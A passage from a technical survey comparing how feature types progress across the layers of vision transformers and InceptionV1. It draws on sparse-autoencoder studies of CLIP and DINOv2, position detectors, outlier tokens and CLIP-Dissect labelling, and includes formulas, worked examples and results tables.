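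The appendix covers two of the three models in that one sentence, but the agreement matters because DINOv2 trains without class labels or captions. Training on labels or captions could explain why a network has object features in its late layers. DINOv2's late layers contain them too, which suggests that the progression does not require people to tell the network what is in the picture.

A sample of 200 features per layer is too small to measure small differences in the profile reliably. If 30 per cent of a layer's features are object features, a random sample of 200 will usually give a figure between about 24 and 36 per cent. A large change from the first layer to the last is well beyond this margin, but a small rise between neighbouring layers, or a small difference between CLIP and DINOv2, is not. The sample also covers only a small part of each large dictionary. Feature numbers in layer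 8 of the supervised ViT go up to at least 3,063, so the 200 annotated features are less than 7 per cent of that layer's features.

One of the group's examples of an abstract feature is L5#156 (feature 156 in layer 5), which responds to the foreheads of animals that look quite different from one another. A patch from the middle of a forehead may contain only fur, which is not enough to identify it as a forehead. The token must have taken in information about the eyes, ears or outline from other patches. Most early features, by contrast, respond to patterns inside a single patch.

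L5#156 illustrates well what the middle layers can represent, but the evidence for it consists of top-activating examples. The group reports no check of the feature's weaker activations like the one that ruled out a "clock detector" in InceptionV1.

The census also produced some results that the classic account does not predict, including many position detectors and middle layers whose features raters found harder to interpret than those in earlier and later layers.

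### Curve detectors

The group did test one family of features with artificial images, as Olah's group had done. It drew images in which each patch contains a curve, and varied the angle and the curvature. For each suspected curve detector $i$, it took the strongest activation over all patches $p$ and all curvatures $\kappa$ at a given angle $\theta$:

$$R_i(\theta) = \max_{\kappa}\,\max_{p}\; z_i(p;\,\theta,\kappa)$$

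Plotting $R_i$ around a circle gives the same kind of radial tuning curve as for InceptionV1. Each curve detector in the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to curves at one angle, and together they covered the full range.

This is stronger evidence than the labels. Someone who labels a feature "curve facing up" after looking at photographs is predicting how it will respond to drawings, which weren't used in the labelling and could have proved the prediction wrong. The result also shows that the two architectures share a specific and rather unusual family of features, which is more informative than sharing a category as broad as "colour". The group traced what activates some of these detectors and found line features in earlier layers, in DINOv2 and CLIP as well.

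The match with InceptionV1 is not exact, since the ViT has curve detectors in its second layer and InceptionV1's cleanest curve neurons are in its fifth. Each patch token contains 16 by 16 pixels, enough for a small curve, so the ViT can detect one without first enlarging its receptive field. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that ViTs need fewer layers for the equivalent of early convolutional processing. The dictionary method may also partly explain why the ViT's curve detectors cover all angles, since Gorton's dictionary filled several of the gaps between the angles covered by InceptionV1's curve neurons.

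The test is also narrower than the original. Because it keeps only the largest response over all curvatures, it cannot show whether a detector responds to a wide range of curvatures or only to one. It also uses curves that fit within a patch, so it doesn't show how the network represents larger ones, such as the outline of a plate that fills half the picture. Curve detectors in ViTs also lack, so far, the supporting evidence from blind labelling and hand-written weights that exists for those in InceptionV1.

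### PatchSAE and the layers of CLIP

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside CLIP when it is adapted to a new task. They built PatchSAE, a dictionary of the older, penalty-based type with 49,152 features, for CLIP's ViT-B/16. They trained it on all tokens from layer 11, the second-last layer, using ImageNet images.

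The name refers to the way PatchSAE locates features. A feature $s$ counts as active on patch $j$ of image $i$ if its activation $h_{i,j}[s]$ exceeds a small threshold $\tau$, which the researchers set to 0.2. The number of active patches is the feature's score for the whole image:

$$a_i[s] = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big)$$

Adding these scores over all images of a class shows which features are typical of that class. The patch activations can also serve as a mask showing where in the image a feature fires.

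Lim and colleagues also used ImageNet's class labels to estimate how specific a feature is. If $p_c$ is the share of a feature's activation that comes from class $c$, its label entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A feature that fires only on hens has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on ten classes has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. A dog feature that fires on ten breeds can have the same entropy as a blue feature that fires on ten unrelated blue things. To tell such features apart, the researchers also measured how widely the classes are spread in ImageNet's list, where related classes tend to be close together. The spread is small for the dog feature and large for the blue one.

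The layer-11 dictionary contains features for hens and for a dog's nose, as the depth progression predicts for a late layer, and a feature that responds to the printed word "milk". But it also contains features for the colours blue and yellow, so simple features can evidently persist almost to the end of the network.

An intervention confirmed that CLIP uses these late features to classify images. When the researchers replaced the layer-11 vectors with PatchSAE's reconstructions, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.25 to 64.82 per cent. Switching off every feature reduced it to 0.1 per cent, chance level for 1,000 classes. Switching off the features most typical of each class lowered accuracy substantially, whereas switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number became large. The experiment did not cover earlier layers, so it leaves open whether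 their features matter less for classification.

The appendix to *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* compares features across depth using additional dictionaries, trained with the same settings at layers 2, 5 and 8. The researchers selected one patch from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and looked at the three features that fired most strongly on it in each layer.

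| Layer | Active features per token (L0) | Mean squared error | What the top three features respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 243 | 0.0005 | the patch itself, in a way that is hard to interpret |
| 5 | 299 | 0.0007 | a triangular shape |
| 8 | 182 | 0.0010 | a triangular shape |
| 11 | 149 | 0.0025 | the bridge |

The right-hand column matches the progression closely, but it describes one patch of one photograph. The fall in L0 after layer 5 should not count as evidence for the progression. A single "bridge" feature could be replacing several features for lines and shapes, but the reconstruction error rises at the same time, so the deeper dictionaries may just leave more out. The error is also a poor basis for comparing layers because it is not divided by the length of the vectors. When the Yonsei group held the relative error constant, deeper layers mostly needed more features.

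### Six layers of a larger CLIP model

In the sequel, *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on a deeper network, CLIP's 24-layer ViT-L/14. They sampled layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, counting from zero. The early layers captured colours, simple textures and positions in the image, the middle layers captured objects, and the deepest layers captured whole scenes and events.

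Scenes are an extra stage at the end of the usual order. They may appear because the larger model has more layers, or because CLIP is trained on captions, which often describe what is happening in a picture as well as what is in it. The report does not separate these explanations.

*VisualScratchpad* is mainly a tool for diagnosing mistakes in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of these models get their visual information from a CLIP encoder. The researchers used layer 18 for their case studies because its features corresponded well to objects. In one study, LLaVA-Next-8B described an ambiguous drawing as a duck, although rabbit features were also active. When the researchers switched off the duck features and strengthened the rabbit features, the model described a rabbit. This result supports the labels given to those features, and so the claim that object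 features are present by layer 18.

The claim about the whole sequence has weaker support because it rests on examples from each layer, without a count. The two CLIP studies also share several authors and nearly the same training recipe, so the second extends the first to a larger model but does not independently confirm it.

### ImageNet's family tree in DINOv2

All of these layer comparisons depend on someone looking at pictures and deciding what they show. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rule instead. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, where a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi and a corgi is a kind of dog. A feature that has learned a general category should fire on all the classes under one branch and on no others.

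Let $C_k$ be the set of classes on which feature $k$ fires, $h_k$ the narrowest WordNet concept that includes them all, and $L(h_k)$ the set of all ImageNet classes under that concept. The feature's ontological coverage is

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

A second measure, the height, is the average number of steps from the classes up to $h_k$, and shows how general the concept is.

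Suppose a feature fires on grey whales and killer whales, and these are the only two classes under "whale". Its coverage is 2/2 = 1. If it also fires on sports cars, the narrowest concept that includes all three classes also includes a large part of ImageNet, so the feature's coverage drops almost to zero. The measure therefore penalizes single exceptions heavily, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. It also overrates features that fire on only one class, which always score 1. The informative features are those that fire on several classes and still have high coverage.

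The researchers applied this to a 40-layer version of DINOv2, much larger than the one in the Yonsei census, and trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on the CLS token of every layer. In the early layers, the CLS vectors were very easy to reconstruct, activated few features, and were useless for classifying images. At layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many unrelated ones. One partial exception fired on seven bird species, but its coverage was only 0.119 because ImageNet has about 59 bird classes. By layer 36, there were 90 features that fired on several classes with a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

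A large dictionary might contain some such features by luck, so the follow-up by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, added two baselines. Across all 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 dictionary features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's own 61,440 coordinates. Chance therefore cannot account for these high-coverage features, although they make up only about one in a thousand of the dictionary's features.

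These results are good evidence for the late part of the progression, in a large model and without manual labels. They provide almost none for the early part. The CLS token starts out identical for every image, so it is bound to be uninformative at first, whatever the patch tokens contain. The 40 dictionaries trace when information about categories reaches the CLS token, and they would miss edge or texture features in the patch tokens altogether. (The discussion in the first paper describes the early layers as more closely aligned with the taxonomy. This contradicts the paper's own results and is probably a slip.)

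### How features settle into layers during training

Some researchers now treat the order as established. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work for a broad progression from simple patterns to semantic ones in both convolutional networks and ViTs, then ask how features end up in their layers.

They saved a ViT at many points during training and trained a dictionary on the CLS token for every combination of layer and epoch (one pass through the training images). To find out whether a feature from one dictionary exists at another layer or epoch, they applied the original dictionary to the vectors from there and also looked for the best match in the dictionary trained on those vectors. In both cases they ranked a set of images by how strongly each activated the feature and measured how well the two rankings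 agreed. The better of the two results was the feature's score at that point.

A feature "migrates" when the layer where it scores best changes during training. Most migration happened early in training, and more of it was toward shallower layers than deeper ones. Features in deep layers stabilized sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers.

The depth of a feature is therefore partly learned. This fits the argument from a ViT's freedom, since features would have little room to move if the architecture fixed their order entirely. But Järve and colleagues do not sort features into colours, textures and objects by layer, so their results do not test whether features follow that progression. The movement towards earlier layers even raises the possibility that longer training makes some complex features available earlier in the network.

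### A shift in proportions

The evidence supports the claim that the proportions of feature types shift across a ViT's layers in the same order as in InceptionV1. Feature types overlap between layers in both models, so a ViT can resemble InceptionV1 without having strictly separate stages.

The proportions count each dictionary feature once, so a colour feature that fires on half of all images counts as much as an object feature that fires on one breed of dog. The Yonsei group found that features in the intermediate layers often fall into two sets, one that fires often and strongly and another that fires more rarely and weakly. A layer's dictionary could therefore contain mostly object features while simpler features account for much of the layer's activity.

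Only the studies of Base models count features by type. For larger networks, the evidence consists of examples from six layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and the taxonomy measurements on DINOv2's CLS token. The dictionaries in all of these studies were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs usually show one main object and include many dogs. Lim and colleagues found that PatchSAE's features generally kept their meaning on other datasets when the relevant concept was present, so the features are not peculiar to ImageNet. The share of features of each type might still depend on the training data, because a dictionary trained on street scenes or medical scans would probably have fewer entries for animals.

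*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, released eight dictionaries for different layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14, each trained on 4.5 million images from LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. An automated test rated the features of layer 20 as the least polysemantic, a result the post calls preliminary. The test measured how clear the features are but did not sort them by type. Counting the colour, texture and object features in these dictionaries would show whether the depth profile from ImageNet holds for a larger model and a broader range of images.

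## The case that transformers organise depth differently

A ViT can have the same order of feature types as InceptionV1 and still use its layers differently. Its earliest features depend on how the patch grid divides the image, and some features respond to a patch's position regardless of its content. People find the middle layers hardest to interpret, and the CLS token changes with depth differently from the patch tokens. Much of the evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the Yonsei study that also reports the convolutional order in ViTs, so these findings may qualify that order without overturning it.

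### Features that depend on the patch grid

One feature in the first layer of the supervised ViT, L0#5, detects L-shaped corners. (Here "L0" is the layer number, not the count of active features.) The feature fires when a corner lies inside one patch, but not when the same corner straddles several patches.

The patches do not overlap, so a corner that crosses a patch boundary is split between tokens. A corner 8 pixels wide and 8 pixels high fits inside a single 16-pixel patch at 9 of the 16 horizontal offsets and 9 of the 16 vertical ones, or 81 of 256 positions (32 per cent). Moving the photograph a few pixels to the left can therefore switch off a feature like L0#5, although the picture looks the same.

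A convolutional filter slides over the image in steps smaller than its window, so neighbouring windows overlap. In InceptionV1, each unit of conv2d2 covers 19 pixels in each direction, and neighbouring units are 4 pixels apart. Except at the very edge of the image, three windows in each direction contain the whole 8-pixel corner, and every window uses the same weights. The "complex Gabors" of the second layer also tolerate small shifts in an edge's position. InceptionV1 therefore gains some tolerance to shifts very early, whereas L0#5 has very little. The ViT's first attention block could supply the missing pieces of a corner from neighbouring patches, but this feature evidently does not use them.

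L0#5 is a single example. The Yonsei group does not report how many early features fail in the same way, but it does find that early layers mainly detect patch-level patterns.

The group concludes that convolutional networks and ViTs may share similar mechanisms, although the early layers of ViTs tend to be "more patch-wise". This seems fair. The patch grid affects how reliably early features respond, but simple features still come first. Even a corner detector that misses two thirds of all corners comes before features for foreheads and dogs.

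### Position detectors

Some features in a ViT fire at fixed positions, whatever the image shows. Olah's group listed no such family in the early layers of InceptionV1. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so its units have no information about their position except through effects at the image's borders. A ViT receives this information before the first layer, in the position embeddings.

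The Yonsei group found position detectors automatically, with a measure that Voita and colleagues had used on language models. Let $f_n^{(p)}$ be the share of images in which feature $n$ fires at position $p$, and $f_n$ the average of these shares over all $T$ positions. The mutual information between firing and position is

$$I_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_n^{(p)}\log\frac{f_n^{(p)}}{f_n} + \big(1-f_n^{(p)}\big)\log\frac{1-f_n^{(p)}}{1-f_n}\right]$$

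This measures how much knowing the position helps predict whether the feature fires. It is zero for a feature that fires equally often at every position. The group counted a feature as a position detector if its score exceeded 0.05.

On a 14 by 14 grid, a feature that always fires on all 14 patches of one row and nowhere else has an average firing rate of 1/14. Each patch in the row contributes log 14, about 2.64, and each of the other 182 patches contributes log(14/13), about 0.074. The average over all 196 patches is 0.26 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so the feature easily passes.

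Suppose a feature always fires on one particular patch and no other. That patch contributes log 196, about 5.28, and the other 195 contribute about 0.005 each. The score is only 0.03, so the threshold would miss the most precise position detector possible. Using base 2 logarithms would raise the score to 0.046, still too low. The score is low because the feature almost never fires, so one can predict its behaviour quite well without knowing the position. A feature that always fires on two particular patches scores 0.057 and passes.

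The measure also excludes features that combine position with content. If the row feature fires in only one image out of ten, perhaps when there is sky at the top, its score falls to about 0.02. Excluding such features is reasonable in a test for pure position detectors, but the resulting count understates how many features depend on position. The exact threshold matters less than these examples suggest, because the group found a clear gap between position detectors and other features, and a range of thresholds gave similar results. Single-patch detectors, if there are any, would still be classed with the other features.

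In the early layers, the detectors fire on particular rows, columns or small groups of patches. In deeper layers, they fire over larger, less sharply defined areas, probably because attention mixes information from different positions. Together, the detectors cover the whole grid.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) found a similar loss of precision in DINOv2 without using a dictionary. They trained a linear decoder at each layer to predict a token's row and column from its vector. The decoders were almost perfect in the early layers and stayed precise up to layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. The number of dimensions that encode position also fell steadily, to two in the final layers. They compare this to a change from place cells, which are brain cells that each respond to one location, to a code with one horizontal and one vertical axis.

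Coarse position survives this compression. Fel and colleagues also trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, with 8 active on each token. Three features that fired across the entire dataset indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The outcome may differ between models. According to the literature review in *What DINO saw* (2026), position remains a two-dimensional sheet across DINOv2's layers but becomes nearly one-dimensional in supervised ViTs.

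Position detectors add to the hierarchy known from convolutional networks, but they exist alongside features for colours and objects and do not change the order of those features. They also contribute to more ordinary features, such as L3#509, which fires on the left side of objects and which the Yonsei group traced partly to position detectors in earlier layers. Like transformers, InceptionV1 represents location more coarsely with depth, because it keeps position in the layout of its grid, which shrinks from 112 by 112 cells after the first layer to 7 by 7 at the end.

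### The middle layers

In the Yonsei group's blind ratings, scores were generally higher for the early and late layers than for the middle ones, across the 640 displays that the researchers and the 16 lay raters judged for each layer. This does not fit well with a simple account of convolutional networks, in which the middle layers detect parts that are easy to name, such as noses and wheels.

The group attributes the dip to abstract features that are hard to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects, or geometric constructs like vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet.

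Such features can be useful to a network even if people find them hard to name. Fel and colleagues studied the DINOv2 features that contribute most to estimating how far away things are. They altered images to weaken one visual cue at a time, for example by blurring away shadows or filtering the image to emphasise its perspective lines. The features fell into three groups based on their reactions, and one group responded to perspective cues such as converging lines. This is better evidence than top-activating examples because the researchers changed the images and measured the effect. It shows that ViTs can have features for perspective, but not that these features are typical of the middle layers.

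The dip may come partly from the displays raters saw. The added patches help mainly with early features, and the group says class labels and the logit lens are especially informative for late ones. None of these helps much with a vanishing-point feature, because the patch where the lines meet may show almost nothing and the images may come from classes as different as trains and corridors.

It is also unclear whether InceptionV1 would do any better. Many neurons in mixed3b, a layer in the middle of that network, fit none of the families that Olah's group defined. The Yonsei group's scores show that the middle layers of ViTs are hard to interpret, but the same raters did not score convolutional features, so the scores can't show whether convolutional networks have the same difficulty.

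ViTs may also differ from one another in how they organise depth. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the part of each token that depends on position from the part that depends on content, then compares the layers. DINOv2 changed more smoothly through its middle layers than a supervised ViT did.

### The CLS token and the patch tokens in CLIP

CLIP classifies an image from the CLS token alone. Joseph and colleagues found that in the ViT-B/32 version, around layers 6 and 7 (counting from 0), this token goes from having few active features to many. The patch tokens have many active features from the start.

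Joseph and colleagues published evaluation results for each layer with *Prisma*. In the table below, the two L0 columns come from dictionaries trained on all tokens. A ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens and one CLS token, so the average over all tokens is close to the average over patches. The last column gives the share of features that are not dead in separate TopK dictionaries, trained only on the CLS token with $k = 64$. The table omits layer 2 because its all-token dictionary had a heavier sparsity penalty than the others.

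| Layer | L0, all tokens | L0, CLS token | Live features, CLS-only dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 47% |
| 1 | 1,508 | 27 | 5% |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 5% |
| 4 | 2,068 | 157 | 7% |
| 5 | 1,954 | 229 | 22% |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 29% |
| 7 | 1,688 | 494 | 66% |
| 8 | 1,571 | 791 | 94% |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 99% |
| 10 | 1,293 | 1,010 | 95% |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 98% |

The CLS token's L0 rises steadily from layer 3 to layer 9, but the share of live features more than doubles between layers 6 and 7. Because $k$ is fixed, this jump cannot come from each token using more features. The CLS vectors of different images must differ from one another in many more ways at layer 7 than at layer 6.

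The share of live features is also a more reliable measure than L0. In another set of CLS-only dictionaries, which used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed $k$, L0 fell from 935 in layer 0 to 424 in layer 6 and 386 in layer 11, while the share of live features rose from 4 per cent to almost 100. L0 is hard to compare across these layers because the penalty differed between them.

Joseph and colleagues also report that dictionaries for patch tokens use fewer of their features in deep layers, which they interpret as information moving from the patches to the CLS token. The figures are uneven, with 45 per cent of features alive in layer 1, nearly all from layer 2 to layer 7, and 92, 85, 100 and 56 per cent in the last four layers. The layer 10 dictionary also had a far heavier penalty than its neighbours. "Moving" may be the wrong word too, since attention adds information to the CLS token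 without removing it from the patches. Patches near the centre of the image have a higher L0 than those at the edges up to the last layer, which Joseph and colleagues take as a sign that some spatial information remains. It could also reflect photographers' tendency to centre their subjects.

The late development of the CLS token fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that the second half of a ViT mostly changes that token. The network treats CLS and patch tokens differently even though it applies the same weights to both. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured the similarity between the two inside each layer and found that the rescaling step before attention brings it close to zero, and that attention then raises it again.

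A supporter of the convolutional order can reply that the CLS token necessarily starts out uninformative because it is the same for every image. InceptionV1 also summarises the whole image, by averaging its last grid just before it classifies. But a ViT builds its summary over several layers while the patch tokens continue alongside it, so a depth profile can look quite different depending on which tokens the dictionary covers. The Yonsei group's category census used all tokens together. The architecture also does not determine when the summary forms. In *Prisma*'s dictionaries for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the CLS token already has an L0 of 347 in layer 0 and 959 in layer 1.

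### Patch tokens that carry information about the whole image

Patch tokens can also lose their connection to their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, using a simplified transformer that has only attention and residual connections and a CLS token whose direction is fixed. Each patch token takes in some of the CLS token in every layer, and the paper proves that the direction of every patch token converges to that of the CLS token as the number of layers goes to infinity. Real networks have a limited number of layers, and they also have feed-forward blocks and a CLS token that changes, so the proof identifies a tendency but doesn't show what happens in layer 12 of CLIP.

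Fel and colleagues found that, in DINOv2, one of the three most important features for ImageNet classes such as rabbit, fox and cat was an "Elsewhere" feature, which fires all over the image except on the animal. It stops firing when the researchers remove the animal from the picture, so it isn't a simple background detector. A patch of grass can therefore carry the information that there is a rabbit somewhere else in the image. Someone looking only at the patches where this feature fires would probably label it "grass" or "background".

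Outlier tokens, a more extreme case, are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. They make up about 2 per cent of the patch tokens in DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues found in 2023 that they appear mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. They were worse than ordinary patch tokens for predicting a patch's position or rebuilding its pixels, but better for classifying the whole image. The usual interpretation is that the network reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. Register tokens give the network a separate place to store that information.

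Varma, Rufail and colleagues disagree in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026). They trained separate dictionaries on outlier tokens and register tokens at layer 8 of small DINOv2 models, then had a vision-language model describe the nine patches that activated each feature most strongly. It described outlier features mostly as textures and backgrounds, and register features as higher-level concepts. Switching off the five most active outlier features on each image changed the final patch representations by 0.31 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for register features.

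This is weak evidence against the usual interpretation. Outlier tokens tend to be in background patches, so pictures of those patches will show background whatever the tokens represent. Varma and colleagues also defined outliers as the longest 2.37 per cent of patch tokens, which selects some tokens even in a model without true outliers, and earlier work had observed outliers mainly in much larger versions of DINOv2. The 48 per cent figure is little evidence about meaning, because switching off the five least active register features had nearly the same effect. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of DINOv2 features that fire only on register tokens, which respond to lighting, motion blur and lens effects rather than objects. Only one feature fires exclusively on the CLS token, and it does so for every image.

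### The Contextual Dependency Score

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) test whether outlier tokens depend on the content of their own patch. For a CLIP ViT-B/16, they enlarge an image to 15 by 15 patches and cut out two 14 by 14 crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share a 13 by 13 grid of patches with identical pixels, and differ only in the position embeddings of those patches and in a strip of surroundings along the edges.

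Patches that produce outlier tokens in one crop often don't in the other, so a patch's content alone doesn't make its token an outlier. Ro and colleagues compared how the CLS token's attention in the last layer is distributed over the shared patches in each crop. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one attention map into the other. Across 1,000 images, the average distance was 2.5 patch widths for attention to ordinary tokens and 5.4 for attention to outliers. Some of that gap is expected because an image has few outliers, so a change in the position of one shifts much of the total.

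The Contextual Dependency Score applies the same idea to each feature in a dictionary:

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Cut two overlapping crops from each image, shifted by one patch.
3. Run both crops through CLIP and the sparse autoencoder, and record how strongly the feature fires on each shared patch.
4. Scale each of the two maps to add up to 1, compute the earth mover's distance between them, divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average over the five images.

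For feature $j$, with maps $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ for image $m$ and $\mathcal{N}$ for the scaling, this gives

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\Big(\mathcal{N}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)}\big),\,\mathcal{N}\big(M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)\Big), \qquad D = 13\sqrt{2} \approx 18.4$$

A feature that fires on a dog's eye in both crops scores zero. One whose activation moves five patches sideways in every image scores 5/18.4, or 0.27. Most features in each dictionary formed one large group with low scores, and the rest formed smaller groups with higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed a threshold between the large group and the smaller ones, and called features below it local and features above it global. For the ViT-B/16, the threshold is 0.14, or an average move of about 2.6 patches.

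| CLIP model | Threshold | Local features | Global features | Share that is global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 0.13 | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

All these dictionaries describe patch tokens in the final layer. Even there, most features stay with the same part of the image when the crop shifts. This supports Raghu and colleagues' finding that patch tokens keep their spatial information to the end, although a sizeable minority of features are global, which is partly consistent with Ghiasi and colleagues' opposite finding.

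"Local" is a slightly misleading name for the low-scoring features, because a low score shows that a feature's activation is stable when the crop shifts, not that the feature uses only local evidence. Ro and colleagues introduce the score with the example of a "dog" feature that might respond either to the whole animal or only to its fur. But a feature that uses evidence from the entire dog and fires on its head would also score low, because it would stay on the head when the crop shifts by one patch. A position detector would score low too, because its activation moves by only about one patch relative to the picture.

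The high-scoring features are closely connected to outlier tokens. In the ViT-B/16, the global group's average activation rose from 1.7 on ordinary tokens to 83 on outliers, while the local group's fell from 32 to 10. In the model for 336-pixel images, the local group also fired more strongly on outliers than on ordinary tokens, perhaps because that model has many local features for plain backgrounds.

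Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear classifiers on what was left. For the ViT-B/16, removing the local features reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74.8 to 64.9 per cent, and removing the global features raised it slightly, to 75.5. On a task that requires labelling every pixel, removing the local features more than halved the score. The local group is more than twice as large as the global group, which accounts for some of the difference. In the model for 336-pixel images, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy, and removing the local features improved it more. The classifiers used an average of the patch tokens, not the CLS token, so the results do not show which features CLIP itself relies on.

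The top-activating images of global features often have less in common than those of local features, and many of the clear object detectors are local. The global features are therefore not simply the abstract concepts that come last in the convolutional order. How much of an image a feature depends on is separate from how abstract its meaning is, and counting features by category measures only how abstract they are.

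The supplement to *Beyond Semantics* repeats the analysis on DINOv2, DeiT3 (a supervised ViT) and SigLIP2 (trained on images and text, like CLIP). The scores again split into a large low group and a smaller high one. Attention to outlier tokens was again much less stable than attention to ordinary tokens, with distances of 7.0 and 0.6 patch widths respectively in DINOv2. Finding the same pattern in models trained so differently suggests that it comes from the architecture. But the analysis used only one layer from each model, such as the eleventh of 12 in DINOv2 Base and the ninth in DeiT3 Base, so the scores do not show whether global features become more common with depth or at which layer they first appear.

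## The case that the training objective decides what deep layers hold

The training loss is applied at the end of a network, so if CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT represent different things, their deep layers should differ most. CLIP's captions mention activities, places, brands and people as well as objects, whereas a supervised ViT is trained only to distinguish the classes in its labels. A masked autoencoder is trained to reconstruct missing pixels, so a basket's exact weave may matter more than its category.

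All three could still represent colours and edges in their early layers. The disagreement is about the deep layers, mainly whether captions give CLIP abstract features that networks trained only on images lack.

### How CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski and colleagues compared four ViTs layer by layer: a supervised one, DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder. All four have 12 layers and represent each token with 768 numbers. The researchers also included ResNet50, a convolutional network. They labelled the 768 output neurons of the feed-forward block in every ViT layer with CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method from Oikarinen and Weng, and trained no dictionaries.

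The method needs a collection of images and a list of words, but nobody has to label the images. It works in three steps:

1. Encode every image and every word with CLIP, and compute how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record how strongly each neuron fires.
3. Give each neuron the word that best fits the images on which it fires most strongly.

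For a word $c$ and a neuron $k$, the score in the third step is

$$\mathrm{sim}(c,k) = \log \prod_{D}\Big[1 + p(D\in B_k)\big(p(c\mid D) - 1\big)\Big] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

Here $D$ runs over all the images, $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most strongly, and $p(c\mid D)$ measures how well the word fits the image. An image that is certain to be in $B_k$ contributes a factor of $p(c\mid D)$, while an image that is certain to be outside it contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect on the product. The last term lowers the score of words that fit almost any image.

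Suppose a neuron's top images are a green frog and a green door. "Frog" fits them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, for a product of 0.009. "Green" fits them with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4, for a product of 0.02. "Green" therefore has the higher score before the correction for common words, although "frog" describes the first image far better.

Dorszewski and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words and 113,305 images from ImageNet's validation set and the Broden collection. CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a label, even when no word fits well, so they kept only the labels that scored above the average for their layer. This left an average of 309 to 331 neurons per layer, depending on the model, or a little over 40 per cent. Because this rule always keeps a similar share, it makes the layers easy to compare but hides any difference in how many interpretable neurons they have.

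Only 1,450 words remained as labels. Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT sorted them into nine categories, such as colours (45 words), textures and materials (74), objects and machines (449) and activities (154), and the researchers corrected their sorting. The labels can describe only concepts on this list, and CLIP supplies them for all five networks, including itself.

### What the networks have in common

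The first layers of the four ViTs are almost alike. Colours are the largest category there, but their share shrinks steadily and has nearly vanished by the last layer. Textures and materials are common in the early and middle layers. Objects and machines start with a small share that grows with depth, as do natural elements and organisms, and these two categories dominate the late layers.

The number of different labels rises too, from fewer than 100 in the early layers to about twice as many in the late ones. Each layer has about 320 labelled neurons, so an early label covers more than three neurons on average and a late one fewer than two. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons have the label "green". Part of the increase in labels comes from the vocabulary, which has only 45 colour words and so limits how many different labels a layer full of colour neurons can have.

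A measure that does not involve words supports the same conclusion. The researchers took the five images that activate each neuron most strongly and scored their visual complexity with ICNet, a network trained on people's ratings of 9,600 images. The average score rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again in the last.

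ResNet50 also progressed from colours through textures to objects. In the middle layers, it had more texture neurons than the four ViTs had on average, while the ViTs had more neurons for objects and natural elements. *From Colors to Classes* therefore supports the view that ViTs follow the same order as convolutional networks. It uses a different method from the dictionary census and adds one more training objective.

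### Where the objectives diverge

The same data show differences between the ViTs, mostly in the middle and late layers.

| Training | What distinguishes the network |
|---|---|
| Captions (CLIP) | About 25% of labelled neurons in late layers stand for activities; the share of objects and machines is the highest of the four in most layers |
| Hidden patches (masked autoencoder) | Textures and materials account for almost half of labelled neurons in the middle layers; the fewest different labels overall |
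| Matching a teacher (DINOv2) | Places and activities peak in the middle layers; objects and the number of different labels jump in the last layer |
| Class labels (supervised ViT) | The most different labels overall; a very high late share of natural elements and organisms |

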